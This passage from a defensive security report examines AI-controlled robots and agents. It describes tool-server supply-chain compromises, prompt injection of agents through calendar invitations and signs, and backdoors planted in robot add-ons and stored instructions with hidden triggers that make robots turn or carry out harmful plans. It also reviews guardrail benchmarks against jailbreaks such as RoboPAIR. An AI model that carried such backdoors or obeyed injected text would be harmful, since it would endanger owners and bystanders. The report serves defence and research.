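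| Tool server on the owner's computer | Its author, and the authors of every package it uses | That all the files match an approved list |
| Tool server on someone else's computer | Its operator, at any time | That it is connected to the right address |
| Skill | Its author, or anyone who takes over the author's account | That the files match an approved copy |
| Stored instructions | The owner, the installer, and any program that can write to the file | That the text matches an approved copy |

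Many owners don't make the checks in the last column, and some who think they do are mistaken. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes a tool server that the security company Corelight had set to run one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different combinations of supporting packages, and 23 of its 69 packages changed, including the one for cryptography. The setting fixed the server's own version, but the launcher fetched the supporting packages again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Corelight found similar behaviour in the recommended set-up of 23 of the 35 tool servers it reviewed.

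Corelight then froze five servers by recording every package at installation and turning off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages always matched the record. But frozen servers miss security fixes. Medtronic accepted a similar disadvantage when it cut its programmers off from their update network.

An owner cannot freeze a tool server that runs on someone else's computer. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 publicly listed tool servers and found that the marketplaces did not vet them. Some used expired internet domains. A stranger could register such a domain and answer any requests that agents still send there.

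Stored instructions are ordinary text, so owners may not think of them as software. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), a study from Michigan Technological University, researchers hid a malicious rule in the instructions of AI-controlled robots. The rule took effect after the robot made a rare sequence of movements, so nobody had to say a trigger word (Bot Mutiny, *Michigan Technological University Researchers Demonstrate History-Based Backdoor Attacks on LLM-Powered Robots*, 2026). *Silent Sabotage* reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B carried out the malicious command in all ten trials of every scenario. Qwen2 72B failed once, because the robot left the room before the attack could start. The robots otherwise did their normal tasks.

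Testing would probably miss such a rule, but a person who read the instructions could find it. The robot could also stay off if they differed from the copy its owner approved.

### Incidents in software agents

Attackers have already tampered with the tools of AI agents. The agents in the incidents below worked only with software.

In July 2025 someone gained access to the public code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and added malicious code. Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2025), said an official release had automatically included it. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the code was meant to wipe data and that the assistant's extension had nearly one million installs. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it did not change any customer's systems. AWS replaced the stolen credentials and released a clean version.

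That September, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious tool server found in real use. The server let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark, and its first 15 versions did only that. The next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer, while the assistant received only confirmation that its email had been sent.

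ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, although Koi presented the case as a warning about tools that people have trusted for months. The case shows that an update can differ from the version a user checked, but it is weak evidence that attackers patiently build trust. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organizations is uncertain because it assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

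The developer deleted the package from the public catalogue after Koi got in touch. This prevented new downloads but did not affect copies already on people's computers.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro found tool servers on GitHub that were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They started installing malware when an agent launched them, before it used any of their tools, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) points out that asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped the malware, because it ran before any call was made. Digital wallets linked to the operation had received about $49,900 since February.

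A person who approves an AI agent's commands to a robot would have the same blind spot. A malicious tool server running on the computer that controls the robot can send commands without going through the agent, so the person is never asked to approve them.

Attackers have also used skills and extensions. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though a download does not necessarily mean a victim. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, November 2026) reported a fake extension that gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a remote connection.

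The closest parallel among the robots described earlier is Unitree's marketplace, where a tampered program could have reached other people's robot dogs. A tool server for a robot arm could similarly alter commands before they reach the arm and report to the agent that everything had gone normally.

### What a signature can prove about a model

A signature on a model file, like one on firmware, shows who approved the file, and the signature no longer matches if someone changes a single number in the weights. This protects an owner against an intruder who replaces the file on a download site.

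Signatures would have helped less in the incidents above. Amazon's own release process sent out the malicious code, so a signature added during that process would have been genuine. The developer of the email tool could have signed the clean and malicious versions with the same key. Users could have avoided the tool by insisting on Postmark's signature, but according to The Stack, Postmark had not yet published its own version in that catalogue.

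It is even harder to decide whether a model is safe to sign. A reviewer who reads a program's code can find a line that copies emails, though reviewers do miss such lines. Model weights contain no readable line like that, and nobody can yet inspect billions of numbers and list everything the model will do. The signer therefore has to rely largely on tests, and a well-made backdoor stays inactive during tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

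A model with a backdoor can therefore have a genuine signature. The signature is still useful after someone discovers the backdoor, because the maker can use it to identify the machines that have the bad file and tell them to reject it.

A signature also covers only the file it belongs to, so a clean model's signature remains valid after an owner adds a tampered add-on. Researchers have tested this combination on robots.

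### A backdoor in a robot's add-on

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) examines the case of a company that unknowingly installs a tampered add-on in a robot's controller. The Purdue University researchers trained add-ons for four small open models so that a certain phrase in a request would make the robot turn left. They tested the models in a simulator and on a small robotic car. An attack counted as successful if the request contained the phrase and asked for some other movement, but the robot turned left.

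The attack succeeded 83% of the time on average. Without the phrase, the models carried out more than 93% of requests correctly, compared with nearly 100% before the tampering. A company might not notice the drop, or might blame it on imperfect training. An ordinary user could easily say the phrase, so the attacker did not have to be present or send the robot anything.

An earlier version of the backdoor affected only an intermediate step, in which the model restated the request in plain language. The model still usually produced the correct final command because it went back to the user's original request. This did not protect against the later, successful version, which tampered with the final command directly.

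As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis gave the user's request and the proposed command to a second, clean model, which blocked the command if the two did not match. Attack success fell to about 20%, and the check rarely blocked legitimate commands. The paper does not report the number of trials, so the precision of these percentages is hard to judge.

A 20% success rate is still high if the attacker can try several times. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real attempts may not be independent, because the checking model might return the same result whenever it receives the same request.

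The check also increased the time between request and movement from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. In the experiment, the check ran before the command reached the car, so a stationary car would have stayed where it was. A robot already moving at 1 metre per second would continue with its previous command and travel 8 to 9 metres during the delay, unless it waits. A correction delayed this long would have come too late to keep the robot dog in *Project Fetch* from reaching the table.

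The robot could stop during each check, but a 20-command task would then include nearly three minutes of waiting. A stop command should normally skip the check, since a late stop is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary one. Faster computers would shorten the delay. A smaller checking model might too, but the smaller models that Xie and Wei-Kocsis tried gave inconsistent judgements.

### A hidden trigger in a kitchen robot

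*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University, 2025) studied robots that share one model on a central server. Each robot has its own small set of trained numbers, which adapts the shared model to that robot's job. The researchers tampered with those numbers but not with the shared model. When a request contained a trigger word, the model produced a harmful plan.

The tests covered seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate was between 97% and 100% with the trigger, and at least 99% of plans contained none of the harmful steps without it. The success rate measures how much of the intended harmful sequence appeared in the plan, so a plan received partial credit for a step such as picking up a knife.

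Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had five of the models plan six household tasks in a simulator, and all five completed slightly more tasks on average with the tampered numbers than with clean ones.

In a physical demonstration, the researchers asked a robot arm to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The robot picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the success rates were measured on written plans, not on repeated trials with the arm.

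The attacker has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions. A printed sign or a planted message might do this without the user's knowledge, but the researchers did not test that.

The risk of this attack in practice depends partly on how companies build their robots. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, argues in Patel's *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (2026) that many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one trained by a third party. That seems plausible, but the study did not include any proprietary models. A company that customizes a provider's model only through written instructions has no add-on for an attacker to tamper with, although someone could still change the instructions.

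The study's results also suggest that testers could find a backdoor with little effort by trying random words in the trigger's place. When the researchers used an older method to plant ten triggers in one small model, up to 72% of requests with an unrelated word in that position also produced the harmful plan. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%. At that rate, a tester who tried 100 random words would still have about a 92% chance of seeing the harmful plan at least once, assuming each word had an independent chance of producing it. A backdoor with only one or two triggers might be harder to find this way.

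### A second model that judges the plan

The Binghamton group also developed a defence and presented it with the attack at the 2026 IROS robotics conference, according to DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026). In Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues' *PROTEA* (2026), a second AI model judges each step of a plan while tracking how earlier steps have changed the room. This can matter when each step looks harmless on its own. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normally fine, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it.

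The researchers created the dangerous plans by inserting harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans. They did not test the defence on plans produced by their own backdoor.

Six models served as the judge. When they read the whole plan at once, they caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, and at least 90% of each model's alarms were correct. Judging step by step helped the three models that had missed the most harmful plans. The table shows the results for the other three.

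| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Correct alarms, whole plan at once | Correct alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 86% | 96% | 75% |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% | 95% | 93% | 69% |

These models did not catch more harmful plans when they judged each step, but they raised more false alarms. For example, they objected to throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. False alarms would probably make up a much larger share of alarms in a real home, where harmful plans should be far rarer than in the test.

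The paper gives no timings, but the method consults a model twice for nearly every step, once to judge the step and once to predict its effect on the room. Because the method predicts these effects, a robot could in principle finish all the checks before it starts to move. The user would wait longer, but the robot would stay still during the delay. Checking in advance works less well if the room changes while the robot is working.

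Both this defence and the one from Purdue need a checking model that the attacker has not tampered with. A company that downloads the controlling model and the checking model from the same supplier could get a backdoor in both. A speed or force limit in the motor controller avoids that problem, but it could not have distinguished the toy hand from the apple.

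## What security and control theory predicts

Many of the faults in these machines come from breaking rules that computer scientists wrote down decades before anyone connected an AI model to a robot. The reasoning behind those rules doesn't depend on a particular product, so it can help predict how a new machine will fail. But it doesn't cover every case, and some of the cases it misses involve AI agents.

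### Least privilege and complete checking

By 1975 one computer often served many people, and designers needed ways to keep users out of each other's files. That year Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They thought nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they intended the principles to make flaws rarer and less harmful.

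Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a permission. The employee account in Austin that could disable any of 1,100 cars broke this rule. An AI agent that lets couriers into a building would also break it if the agent could issue new keys.

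Another principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use. Makers often forgot to apply it to maintenance. The Jeep's chip, for example, didn't forward arbitrary messages in normal operation, but it accepted new firmware from anyone.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a robot checks an agent's permission each morning and then accepts commands over that connection all day, withdrawing the permission at noon has no effect until the next morning.

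"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) distinguishes protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Unprotected systems often have many such features, but that does not make them secure. About 40 years later, the designers of the Jeep and the Tesla relied on checksums to stop attackers, though the checksums caught accidental errors.

Another principle is to list allowed actions instead of forbidden ones. If an allowed action is missing from the list, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions permits something dangerous and perhaps nobody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and refusal can be unsafe for a physical machine, as with the heart implants that might lock out an emergency doctor.

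Complete checking also depends on a reliable way to identify the source of every request. A door can verify that a command to open came from the owner's AI agent, but the agent may have sent that command because of a stranger's email.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare let it write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the records.

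The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the change.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse all writes to that directory, because some users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare then let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

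The compiler had what Hardy called "authority stemming from two sources" and could not keep the two apart. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable digital ticket that both identifies an object and permits its use. Customers would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and could give it a ticket for the billing file only if they had one.

Unitree's cloud service was the same kind of confused deputy, because it used its authority to decrypt robots' keys for anyone with an account. Google's Gemini assistant partly fits the description too, because it used the homeowner's authority over the windows on behalf of whoever wrote the calendar invitation.

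But Tymshare's compiler always had a separate record of the file name the customer supplied, while an AI model has no reliable record of whose words led to a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

The post compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites, in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the form's contents separately from the commands, so the database never treats them as commands. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that designers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access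 to the model's tools.

David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's invitation could not open a window, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

The rule is harder to apply to a robot. Its camera constantly picks up strangers' words on signs, parcels and T-shirts, so under a strict version the robot would never have more than a stranger's privileges. Instead, one model could process the camera images and send only facts in a fixed format, such as "door ahead, closed", to a second model with more authority. The first model's output would have to exclude free text, because Gemini's separate calendar agent passed the planted instructions along with its answer.

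A machine should also respond to some input from strangers. A driverless car, for example, should stop for a "road closed" sign, whoever put it there. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks. It related that definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input not affect trusted results. A car that obeys temporary signs can't fully meet this requirement, so its designer has to decide which actions an untrusted sign may cause. The designer could reasonably let a sign slow the car down, but not speed it up.

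### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Least privilege has little effect on an agent whose job is to steer a robot, because the agent needs permission to steer and some steering is dangerous. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A backup controller takes over if the machine is about to enter a state from which the backup could not recover it. The backup does less, but it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

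Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), describes a pump that lets patients recovering from surgery press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. An AI agent is in much the same position as the patient, so the machine it controls also has to be safe whatever the agent does.

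Sha's other example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, but the aircraft also has a simpler controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the 777 within the conditions that the simpler controller can handle.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides summarizing Sha's 2001 paper, explains the switching rule. Engineers first set limits on the machine's state, including its position and speed. They then find a smaller set of states, the recovery region, from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back without crossing a limit. They need this smaller region because switching to the simple controller at a limit would be too late, just as a driver can't avoid a wall by braking right in front of it.

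They can describe this region with a Lyapunov function, V, which works like height in a bowl. V(x) is lowest when the machine's state, x, is the desired one, and it falls whenever the simple controller is in charge. Suppose that every state with V(x) ≤ c is within the limits. A machine in that region will then stay there under the simple controller and settle at the bottom of the bowl. If the complex controller proposes a command u, and f(x, u) is the state that would follow, the rule is:

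- If V(f(x, u)) ≤ c, carry out the command.
- Otherwise, give control to the simple controller.

The rule does not require anyone to know whether the command was a good idea, or whether it came from the owner, a software error or a misleading sign.

For a simpler case, suppose an AI agent is walking a robot dog towards a table at v = 1 metre per second, and a simple controller can only brake, at a = 2 metres per second squared after a delay of t = 0.1 seconds. The dog needs vt + v²/2a = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres to stop. The agent can move the dog freely until the table is 0.35 metres away, and then the controller takes over and brakes. A rule like this could have stopped the runaway dog in *Project Fetch*.

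Now suppose the floor is wet and the dog can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.1 metres to stop, but the controller still waits until the dog is 0.35 metres from the table before braking, so the dog hits the table at about 0.87 metres per second. No part malfunctioned; the dog hit the table because the designers assumed the floor would have more grip.

The backup mode of Abbott's defibrillator was also a simple controller, and its fixed heart-rate limit was wrong for the patient it shocked. Engineers don't always have a precise model of a machine, and Foo notes that for some chemical processes they may have to find the recovery region by experiment. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out that a Lyapunov function is hard to find for control systems that include learned components, which is a good reason to keep such components out of the simple controller.

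The switch also needs accurate information about where the machine is. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes laboratory cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. Crenshaw changed the system to report its confidence as well, and cars stopped when their locations were uncertain. In trials, the changed system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

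Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers planned for. The Tesla's trunk interlock failed the first condition because the attackers controlled the gateway that supplied its speed reading. Sha suggests building the simple controller directly into a chip's circuits to protect it from faults in the operating system.

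The timing condition matters for AI models. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), neural networks typically run on hardware and software designed to be fast on average, so individual answers can arrive much later than usual. A simple controller that waits for the model's answer before braking could also brake late.

Foo gives Sha's argument against building several complex controllers and letting the majority decide. In a simple model, the probability that a program works is R = e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. If C is 1 and E is 10, one program works 90% of the time. If three teams divide the same effort, each program works 74% of the time, and a majority works with probability 3R² − 2R³, or 83%. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. AI models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes,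 so a vote among them could do worse.

A basic interlock is a simpler version of the same idea: it blocks a command without a second controller taking over. That is enough for a robot that can safely stand still, but an aircraft or a pacemaker needs a controller that can keep it operating.

Both methods prevent only harm that designers can express in terms the machine can measure. A robot could still carry a stolen parcel out of a building at a safe speed without touching anyone. *AuthGuard-R* calls this kind of attack safety-compliant mission hijacking. To prevent it, the robot also has to check whether an authorized person ordered the delivery.

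### One shared server or 10,000 separate risks

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize the parts that all users share and depend on. They worried mainly that such parts could leak information between users, and that every user would have to trust these parts. In a fleet of machines, shared parts also affect how many machines can fail together.

If each of a company's 10,000 robots has an independent 1% chance of being taken over by an attacker during a year, the expected number of compromised robots is 100. The expected number is also 100 if the only risk that year is a 1% chance that an attacker takes over a server that controls all the robots.

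The third column divides the fleet among ten servers that an attacker would have to break into separately, each with a 1% risk.

| | Separate risks | One shared server | Ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of robots compromised | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a year with none | Almost zero | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or almost zero | 1% | 0.01¹⁰, or almost zero |

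If the robots' risks were separate, the company would lose about 80 to 120 robots in most years, and its staff would get practice in dealing with attacks. With one shared server, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without any incident (0.99¹⁰), so a clean record is weak evidence that the server is safe. Dividing the fleet among several servers makes small incidents more common but almost eliminates the chance of losing every robot at once, provided the servers don't share a password or a software flaw.

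Robots can also fail together without sharing a server. TrackingPoint's rifles could have failed this way because they shared a signing key, and a shared AI model may have a similar effect. In Dorzhiev's tests on a simulated robot, some planted texts misled a given model in all 100 runs. If every robot in a fleet uses that model, a text that fools one will probably fool the others that read it.

Now suppose that each robot weighs 40 kilograms and can move at 2 metres per second, and that the company adds an interlock in the motor controller that limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so the energy of a collision at top speed falls from 80 joules to 5. The chance that an intruder in the shared server takes over all 10,000 robots is still 1%, but each robot would hit a person with much less energy.

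The interlock would not prevent all the harm. The intruder could still stop all the robots at once or watch through their cameras. The speed limit also has to be somewhere the server can't change it. If the server can send new firmware to the motor controllers, a 1% chance that an intruder takes over the server may also be a 1% chance that the intruder can disable every interlock.

### The dispute over what makes AI-driven machines insecure

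The calculation treats a compromise as a single event with a known probability. When an AI model controls the machine, researchers disagree about whether the usual cause is the language model or the familiar flaws of networked machines. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, call these the "vulnerable brain" and "fragile body" views and argue that neither explains enough.

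The case for blaming the model is strongest when every other part works correctly, as when Gemini opened a window because of a calendar invitation. If David C is right, engineers can't fully repair this weakness in the model, though they can repair a missing password check in a day, so a company will still have it after fixing all its conventional flaws.

Huang and colleagues focus on the model for a related reason, and add that defences designed for text often don't work on robots. That finding partly supports the opposing view, because it suggests that the physical setting matters as well as the model.

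Researchers took over Unitree's humanoids and the Vision 60 without deceiving an AI model, which supports those who blame ordinary machine flaws. Ma and colleagues accept that older threats are still highly relevant because robots use the same physical parts as before. Researchers have used sound waves to make motion sensors register movement that wasn't happening. Attackers usually choose the easiest way in, and as long as robots accept commands from anyone nearby, that way may not involve language.

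This evidence is also biased toward conventional security flaws, such as missing passwords, because people trained to look for those flaws tend to find them. Few robots on sale have relied on AI models for long, so there has been less time to find flaws specific to those models.

According to the third view, a machine can be unsafe even if the model and the hardware both work correctly. Ma and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The model interprets the request correctly and makes a sensible plan, and the arm follows it exactly, but the glass slips because the movement is too fast for the friction between them. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be helpful in an empty room but dangerous when someone is sitting beside the table.

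*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that failures rarely stay in the part of the system where they begin. For example, fake signals can mislead a distance sensor, and the planning software may then steer into an obstacle without triggering any check on language. The survey recommends testing each planned action against the machine's physical limits and adding safeguards in hardware. Yue Zhang of Shandong University co-wrote both surveys, so they are not entirely independent support for the third view.

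Nagaraja and colleagues take a similar practical position. In their threat analysis, they assume that the model's output may be wrong or influenced by an attacker, and they look for where that output can cause physical movement.

The combination view has two weaknesses. First, many of its examples are accidents, so it explains why robots are unsafe better than it explains why they are insecure. Second, its strongest claims don't account for Simplex, which checks the state that each command would lead to and checks again at every step. If each step keeps the machine in the recovery region, the whole sequence does too. This answers the argument by Ma and colleagues that individually safe actions can add up to an unsafe sequence, and that checking an action beforehand is "fundamentally insufficient" because its effects depend on the situation.

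Their argument is much stronger for harm that is hard to measure, such as a household robot throwing away a box that contains medicine.

Connections between parts also created vulnerabilities long before AI models, as in the sedan that Checkoway and colleagues attacked. An AI model adds a connection where ordinary language has to be translated into exact movements.

An experiment could help separate the three explanations. Researchers would repeat the same attacks on one machine, first replacing the AI model with a person who sees the same information and wants only what the owner wants. Next, they would restore the model and repair the conventional flaws, such as missing authentication. Finally, they would make both changes together.

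| With a person in place of the model | With the conventional flaws repaired | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails | The attack works | The language model |
| The attack works | The attack fails | Ordinary machine flaws |
| The attack fails | The attack fails | The two weaknesses together |
| The attack works | The attack works | If it also works after both changes, probably the physical setting |

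The person is an imperfect substitute because people fall for false signs too. The results would also depend on which attacks the researchers chose, so the experiment could explain particular attacks but not show which kind is most common.

Records of real incidents would be better for locating the fault, if machines logged both the command the model gave and the movement the motor made. If the two differ, the fault is probably between the model and the motor. If they match but the movement was harmful, investigators would look at what the model had read. A company would have to start logging before anything went wrong and keep the log out of the intruder's reach.

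*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found that models refused less often when they controlled a robot. No conventional flaw was involved, which is some evidence against the second view as a complete explanation. Supporters of the first view could say that safety training didn't cover robot commands, and supporters of the third could say that the connection to a robot changed how the model behaved. Researchers could test these two explanations by training models to refuse dangerous robot commands and then trying them on unfamiliar machines. If the refusals carried over, the problem would look like a gap in training. If each new robot needed its own training, the third view would be more convincing.

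## Tests of safeguards and the rules that require them

A safeguard between an AI model and a motor has to stop dangerous commands, let useful ones through and decide in time. Since 2025, researchers have tested several such safeguards, mostly their own designs and mostly in simulators. Laws prompted by device hacking mainly regulate how manufacturers handle flaws and barely address who or what sends the commands.

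### RoboGuard

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI model's requests, plans or commands and can block them. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe one called RoboGuard. The same five researchers had created the RoboPAIR attack, and they used it to test their defence. RoboGuard works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and lists the functions the robot can perform.
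2. While it works, the robot builds a map of places, objects and the routes between them.
3. A second AI model reads the rules and the map and works out what each rule means in that place. It writes the results in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. If someone is standing in a corridor, for example, one result might be "never enter the corridor".
4. A conventional program compares the robot's plan with these constraints. If the plan violates any of them, the program replaces it with one that doesn't.

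The second model never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it. The designers also proved that step 4 always enforces the constraints it receives, so the failures came from step 3, when the second model missed a constraint. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

The researchers ran 210 trials of each attack in simulated surroundings, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner.

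| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the protected robot | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, when the attacker can also read the map and the constraints | Not applicable | 5.2% |

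The "below 3%" result in the paper's summary does not cover the last row. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. It depended heavily on the second model's step-by-step reasoning. In one environment, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with that reasoning and 12.8% without it.

On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the RoboGuard safeguard was off and with none when it was on. This is encouraging, but with only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 8%.

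### An outside test of six guardrails

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard and five other guardrails in a simulated home. They used 300 harmful instructions, such as ones that would start a fire or poison someone, and disguised them with five kinds of jailbreak. With GPT-4o as the planner, the harm occurred in 47.7% of the attacked tasks without a guardrail and in 23.9% with RoboGuard.

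RoboGuard halved the harm in this test, while in its designers' test it had cut RoboPAIR's success by more than 97%. The tests measured different things, since the benchmark counted harmful results in the simulator and the designers counted successful jailbreaks. The setting probably mattered too. The designers had given RoboGuard three general rules and tested it on a robot that moved around buildings and inspected them. In a kitchen, the danger often comes from what the robot does with ordinary objects.

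In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the attacked tasks, which could not by itself reduce harm by 24 percentage points. They attribute the reduction to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner revise a plan, so their count of interventions may leave out some of those revisions.

RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out, prevented more harm than any other guardrail tested. Harm occurred in only 5.8% of attacked tasks, but RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe instructions. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. At the other extreme, AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions but allowed harm in 35.6% of attacked tasks.

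Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if attacks are rare. Llama Guard, which checked each request before the robot planned anything, let 40% of attacks through and blocked 2.7% of safe requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, Llama Guard would block about 45 safe requests for every attack it stopped.

Two of the guardrails could also process images from the robot's camera, but they performed worse when they did. When Llama Guard checked plans, for example, the harm rate rose from 21% with text alone to 34% with text and images. The researchers suggest that an ordinary household scene makes a harmful request look safer.

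RoboGuard made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long. Its own processing took about 7.6 seconds per task, nearly as long as the second-model check on the robotic car. AgentSpec added almost no time. The guardrails ranked in the same order when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o, but the test did not use a physical robot or the newest models.

### What a 30.8% improvement means

In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) combined three safeguards on a small mobile robot that had to find an object. The first warns the AI model, in its standing instructions, that the person giving orders may be an attacker. The second keeps a record of recent commands and their results, so that the model can notice an order that doesn't fit. The third checks each forward movement against readings from a laser distance sensor.

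That last check subtracts the planned travel distance, d, from the free distance the sensor measures, l, in each direction ahead within a set angle. The move is acceptable only if l − d is at least a fixed safety margin in every one of those directions. With a margin of 0.3 metres and a wall 2.2 metres away, the robot could move 1.9 metres but not 2. After a rejection, the model gets up to three more tries, and then the mission ends.

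The paper reports a 30.8% improvement under prompt injection. This figure is an average of relative changes in many measures, including the number of steps, the computing used, the response time and how well the model detected attacks, not a rise in the share of successful missions. Some of these measures got worse, such as response time, which rose from 5.6 seconds to between 6.6 and 7.1.

The safeguard raised the share of attacks the model detected from 25% to 30% for openly harmful instructions, such as an order to drive into an obstacle, and from zero to 32% for instructions that subtly changed the robot's goal. The protected model still missed more than two-thirds of the attacks of both kinds. A score for useful exploration, which gives partial credit for unfinished missions, returned almost to its normal level of 0.5 under the open attacks but reached only 0.23 under the subtle ones.

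Zhang and colleagues also report a 325% improvement in another experiment. The unprotected robot had failed completely in some of those settings, and a relative gain becomes very large when the starting value is close to zero. They repeated part of the work with a real robot in a laboratory with fixed obstacles. Its exploration score rose from 0.36 to 0.50 under the open attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under the subtle ones.

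### Checking where the robot could end up

Reachability analysis calculates every position the robot could reach if it followed the model's plan, allowing for limited error in its movements, without trying to recognize an attack. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robots that GPT-4o steered directly.

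If any reachable position overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof of safety works one step at a time. The robot starts safely at rest, and at every later step it either has a new plan that passed the check or still has the old one. As in Simplex, the guarantee does not depend on why the model proposed a dangerous movement.

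The program learned how the robot moves from 600 recorded steps, so the researchers did not need an exact formula. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The researchers report no collisions for a simulated TurtleBot3, and a small real car also avoided the obstacles in the laboratory, but none of the tests included an attack.

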